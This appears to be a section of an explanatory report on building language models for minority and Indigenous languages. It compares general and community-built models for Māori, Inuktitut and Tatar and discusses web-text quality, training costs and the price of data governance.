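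The best recent evidence on other languages comes from Microsoft. In *BYOL* ("bring your own language"), Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's open Gemma 3 models to Māori and built a small translator for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Arctic Canada. They measured translation with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's wording matches a human translator's. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a grammar test in Tatar, a minority language of Russia, also compares small and large models. It has 1,248 pairs of sentences, and a model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one.

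| Task | Best general model in the test | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|
| Inuktitut to English (BLEU) | GPT-5: 14.80 | 32.80 |
| English to Inuktitut (BLEU) | GPT-5: 5.55 | 16.25 |
| Māori, average of 12 benchmarks | Gemma 3, 27 billion weights: 45.5 | 12 billion weights: 52.3 |
| Tatar grammar | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights: 92.4% | 125 million weights: about 97% |

GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models were highly accurate on multiple-choice questions in English, but their scores fell by more than half when the same questions were in Inuktitut. Translating the questions into English first with Microsoft's translator recovered 11.5 points for GPT-5 and 14.6 for GPT-4o. The translator scored only about four BLEU points higher than Microsoft's existing commercial product, and almost no higher on news articles translated into English.

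These results have limits. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5. The Microsoft team also found that its Māori model roughly tied with GPT-4o at answering questions, but GPT-4o was old by then. The Tatar table leaves out the best commercial models because it includes only large models with published weights. A 125-million-weight model that can tell good Tatar from bad is useful in a grammar checker, but it can't explain a tax form.

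General models are also improving quickly in some minority languages. On a test of Scottish Gaelic grammar, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 83.3 percent of questions right, while thirty fluent speakers averaged 78.1 percent.

There is less published evidence on Sámi. *Towards a More Inclusive AI* (2024) describes a language model trained on Sámi text alone. Given a sentence about dogs chasing balls in a park, the model continued with a remark about fish, rot and melting. In *Exploring limitations and risks of LLM-based GEC for Indigenous languages*, Pirinen and Wiechetek (2025) tested general models at correcting North Sámi grammar, which their group in Tromsø had done for about ten years with hand-written rules. They reported some uses, but mainly limitations and risks.

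General models now write Māori better than any model a community has built, but dedicated models still do better in Inuktitut and on Tatar grammar. Not all dedicated models are community-run, as Microsoft made the Inuktitut translator.

Withheld data is hard to blame for the poor results. The largest source of translated Inuktitut, the debates of Nunavut's legislature, was already public, and GPT-5 still did badly. Speakers got a better translator because a team set out to build one, using those debates along with children's books and news articles that weren't public. The territorial government helped collect new translations. The objection is partly right, because the team would have had far less to work with without the public debates. But few people want to restrict a legislature's records, and the disputes are mostly about stories, ceremonies and voices.

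### What models learn from bad text

Withholding data matters more when the text already online is poor. In *The Ethical Question*, a 2024 paper on using Indigenous corpora for large language models, Linda Wiechetek and colleagues at the same Tromsø group argue that collecting everything on the web works for English but not for languages like theirs. Indigenous text online often doesn't follow current spelling and grammar, and the engineers can't read what goes into the model or what comes out. More and more of the text is written by language models, and collectors ignore the copyright in the rest. The group has large Sámi text collections of its own, so it isn't arguing against using data.

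The Waikato researchers found the same problem in Māori. Much of the Māori section of C4, a public collection of web text, was poor, and some of it wasn't Māori at all. They also trained a small program to tell real Māori writing from machine translation. It was right about 98 percent of the time, though it tended to misjudge short sentences. For a program to be that accurate, the translations must differ from real Māori in consistent ways.

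Microsoft's method depends heavily on machine-translated text. A third of the training mixture for its Māori model was machine-translated from English, and a language model had rewritten the genuine Māori text for clarity. Most of the tests were also machine-translated, so a model could score well by writing the kind of Māori that translation software produces. Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, measured a different kind of contamination. Bible translations are often the largest text available in an Indigenous language, and phrases from the Bible turned up in the output of their best machine translator. They were uneasy about giving that system to an Indigenous community.

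Errors like these spread easily in a language with many learners. About 4.3 percent of New Zealanders speak Māori fluently, while about 30 percent can manage more than a few words or phrases. Most people who ask a chatbot for help with Māori can't tell when it is wrong. Dialects suffer as well. Te Taka Keegan, who made the Waikato voice, told Te Ao Māori News that the richness of the language comes through in dialects and can disappear when people use only a general Māori.

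This is a good reason to distrust web text, but it doesn't justify keeping good text from everyone. If speakers withhold their best writing, companies will keep training on poor web text. Communities would do more to correct the chatbots by supplying some good text, or fluent reviewers, on their own terms than by refusing altogether. They would also have to decide that a better ChatGPT is worth helping to build, and some will say no.

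### Narrow tools and unequal computers

A community that only wants a dictionary, a voice or a transcription tool can often manage with a small, careful dataset. *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People*, an MIT Technology Review article, notes that Te Hiku had 310 hours of speech, far less than the thousands of hours developers typically use for English, but enough to begin. The Waikato voice needed under eight hours of speech.

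Both projects built on free software, though, so small datasets are enough partly because other people share their models. A general chatbot needs more data. Zamir and colleagues sort languages by how many words each has in FineWeb2, and consider it currently infeasible to build a language directly into a chatbot if it has fewer than about 5 million words there.

The benefits of an open dataset also depend on who has the computing power to use it. Tarkowski compares a researcher in Nairobi with a multinational company that gets the same dataset on the same terms, and calls the result extraction of value rather than democratisation. Creative Commons accepts that its licences can't prevent extractive reuse of open material.

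Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) note in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* that companies trained their models partly on datasets contributed by African communities, and that the resulting knowledge of the languages is available only through paid services. The researchers tried to recover usable Hausa and Fongbe text by prompting two commercial models. GPT-4o Mini produced between 6 and 41 times as much usable text per request as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

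Openness can still suit an Indigenous language when its own institutions decide what to open. Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues describe Sámi tools that translators, teachers and software companies use widely in *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* (2024). They apply the CARE principles to each stage of the work and find existing software and data licences inadequate for this work. African researchers also want different things, and a Carnegie Endowment (2024) study of three African language projects found that interests often conflict. A small laboratory in Accra may need another group's data as much as it wants to protect its own.

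### The price of a community language model

The Waikato report begins with the example of Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $400 million to $480 million. No tribe is going to spend that much, but tribes don't need to, because they can adapt models that others have published.

The Waikato researchers tried this on ordinary gaming graphics cards, so that the data and the models stayed on their campus. The models performed badly. One model's answer to a question about schools repeated the word *momo* until it reached the length limit. Its answer about the Treaty of Waitangi stated that the governments of India and Asia had signed it. The researchers blamed poor and limited training data. They then left the models unchanged and supplied a relevant document with each question. Most answers were still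 poor, but a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral and NVIDIA gave reasonable ones.

Microsoft's results suggest that computing wasn't the main obstacle. The team made four passes through a Māori mixture of 745 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For the 12-billion-weight model, a rough calculation gives about 150 hours on a single H100 GPU. At a few dollars an hour, one successful run would probably cost less than $1,000. Failed runs, translation and rewriting would add to that, and the engineers' salaries would cost much more than all of these. A modest grant could therefore pay for a model that a community could run itself, provided the community has the text and can hire two or three people who know how to do the work.

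Most of Microsoft's Māori text came from the web or from translation software. In its acknowledgements, Microsoft thanks the Government of Nunavut but no Māori organisation. It has published the code and the models, so a tribe could download the Māori model and improve it with its own writing, without sending that writing to anyone. This is probably the cheapest way for a community to get its own language model, although it means building on text that Microsoft took without asking.

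### Paying for control

A community that keeps control of its data also has to spend time handling requests to use it. GhanaNLP, which publishes sentence collections in several Ghanaian languages, requires commercial users to get its approval and considers each request individually, according to *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026). The Twi collection includes culturally protected proverbs, so whoever answers needs to know the culture as well as the licence. If a steward spent three hours on each of a hundred requests a year, that would be about two months of full-time work.

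| Cost | Example | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work | Nearly a year spent on rules for sharing Mandarin stuttering recordings abroad | Two organisers gave the time alongside full-time jobs |
| Answering requests | GhanaNLP's individual approvals | GhanaNLP |
| Expert review | Te Hiku's language specialists, who can stop a release | Mostly the New Zealand government, through research grants |
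| Computers | Hosting for the Waikato voice | Catalyst IT, for one year |
| Research on local models | The Waikato report | The New Zealand ministry MBIE and a project called TinT, with chips borrowed from colleagues |
| Studying new licences | Tarkowski's report on NOODL | The Mozilla Foundation, with support from the German development agency GIZ |

Nobody seems to have published what governance costs separately from engineering. Te Hiku's grant of just under 2 million New Zealand dollars a year covers both. The table shows that the companies using the data have paid for very little of this work. Licence fees were supposed to change that, but NOODL had one dataset in April 2026, and no steward is known to have covered its costs from fees.

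Open release also creates work, but it falls on other people and often comes later. Somebody had to audit JW300, and the Yorùbá corpus team had to reconstruct where its sentences came from. A community that keeps control of its data has to pay for that control from the first day, usually from a grant that ends after a few years, and requests for the data continue after the grant ends.
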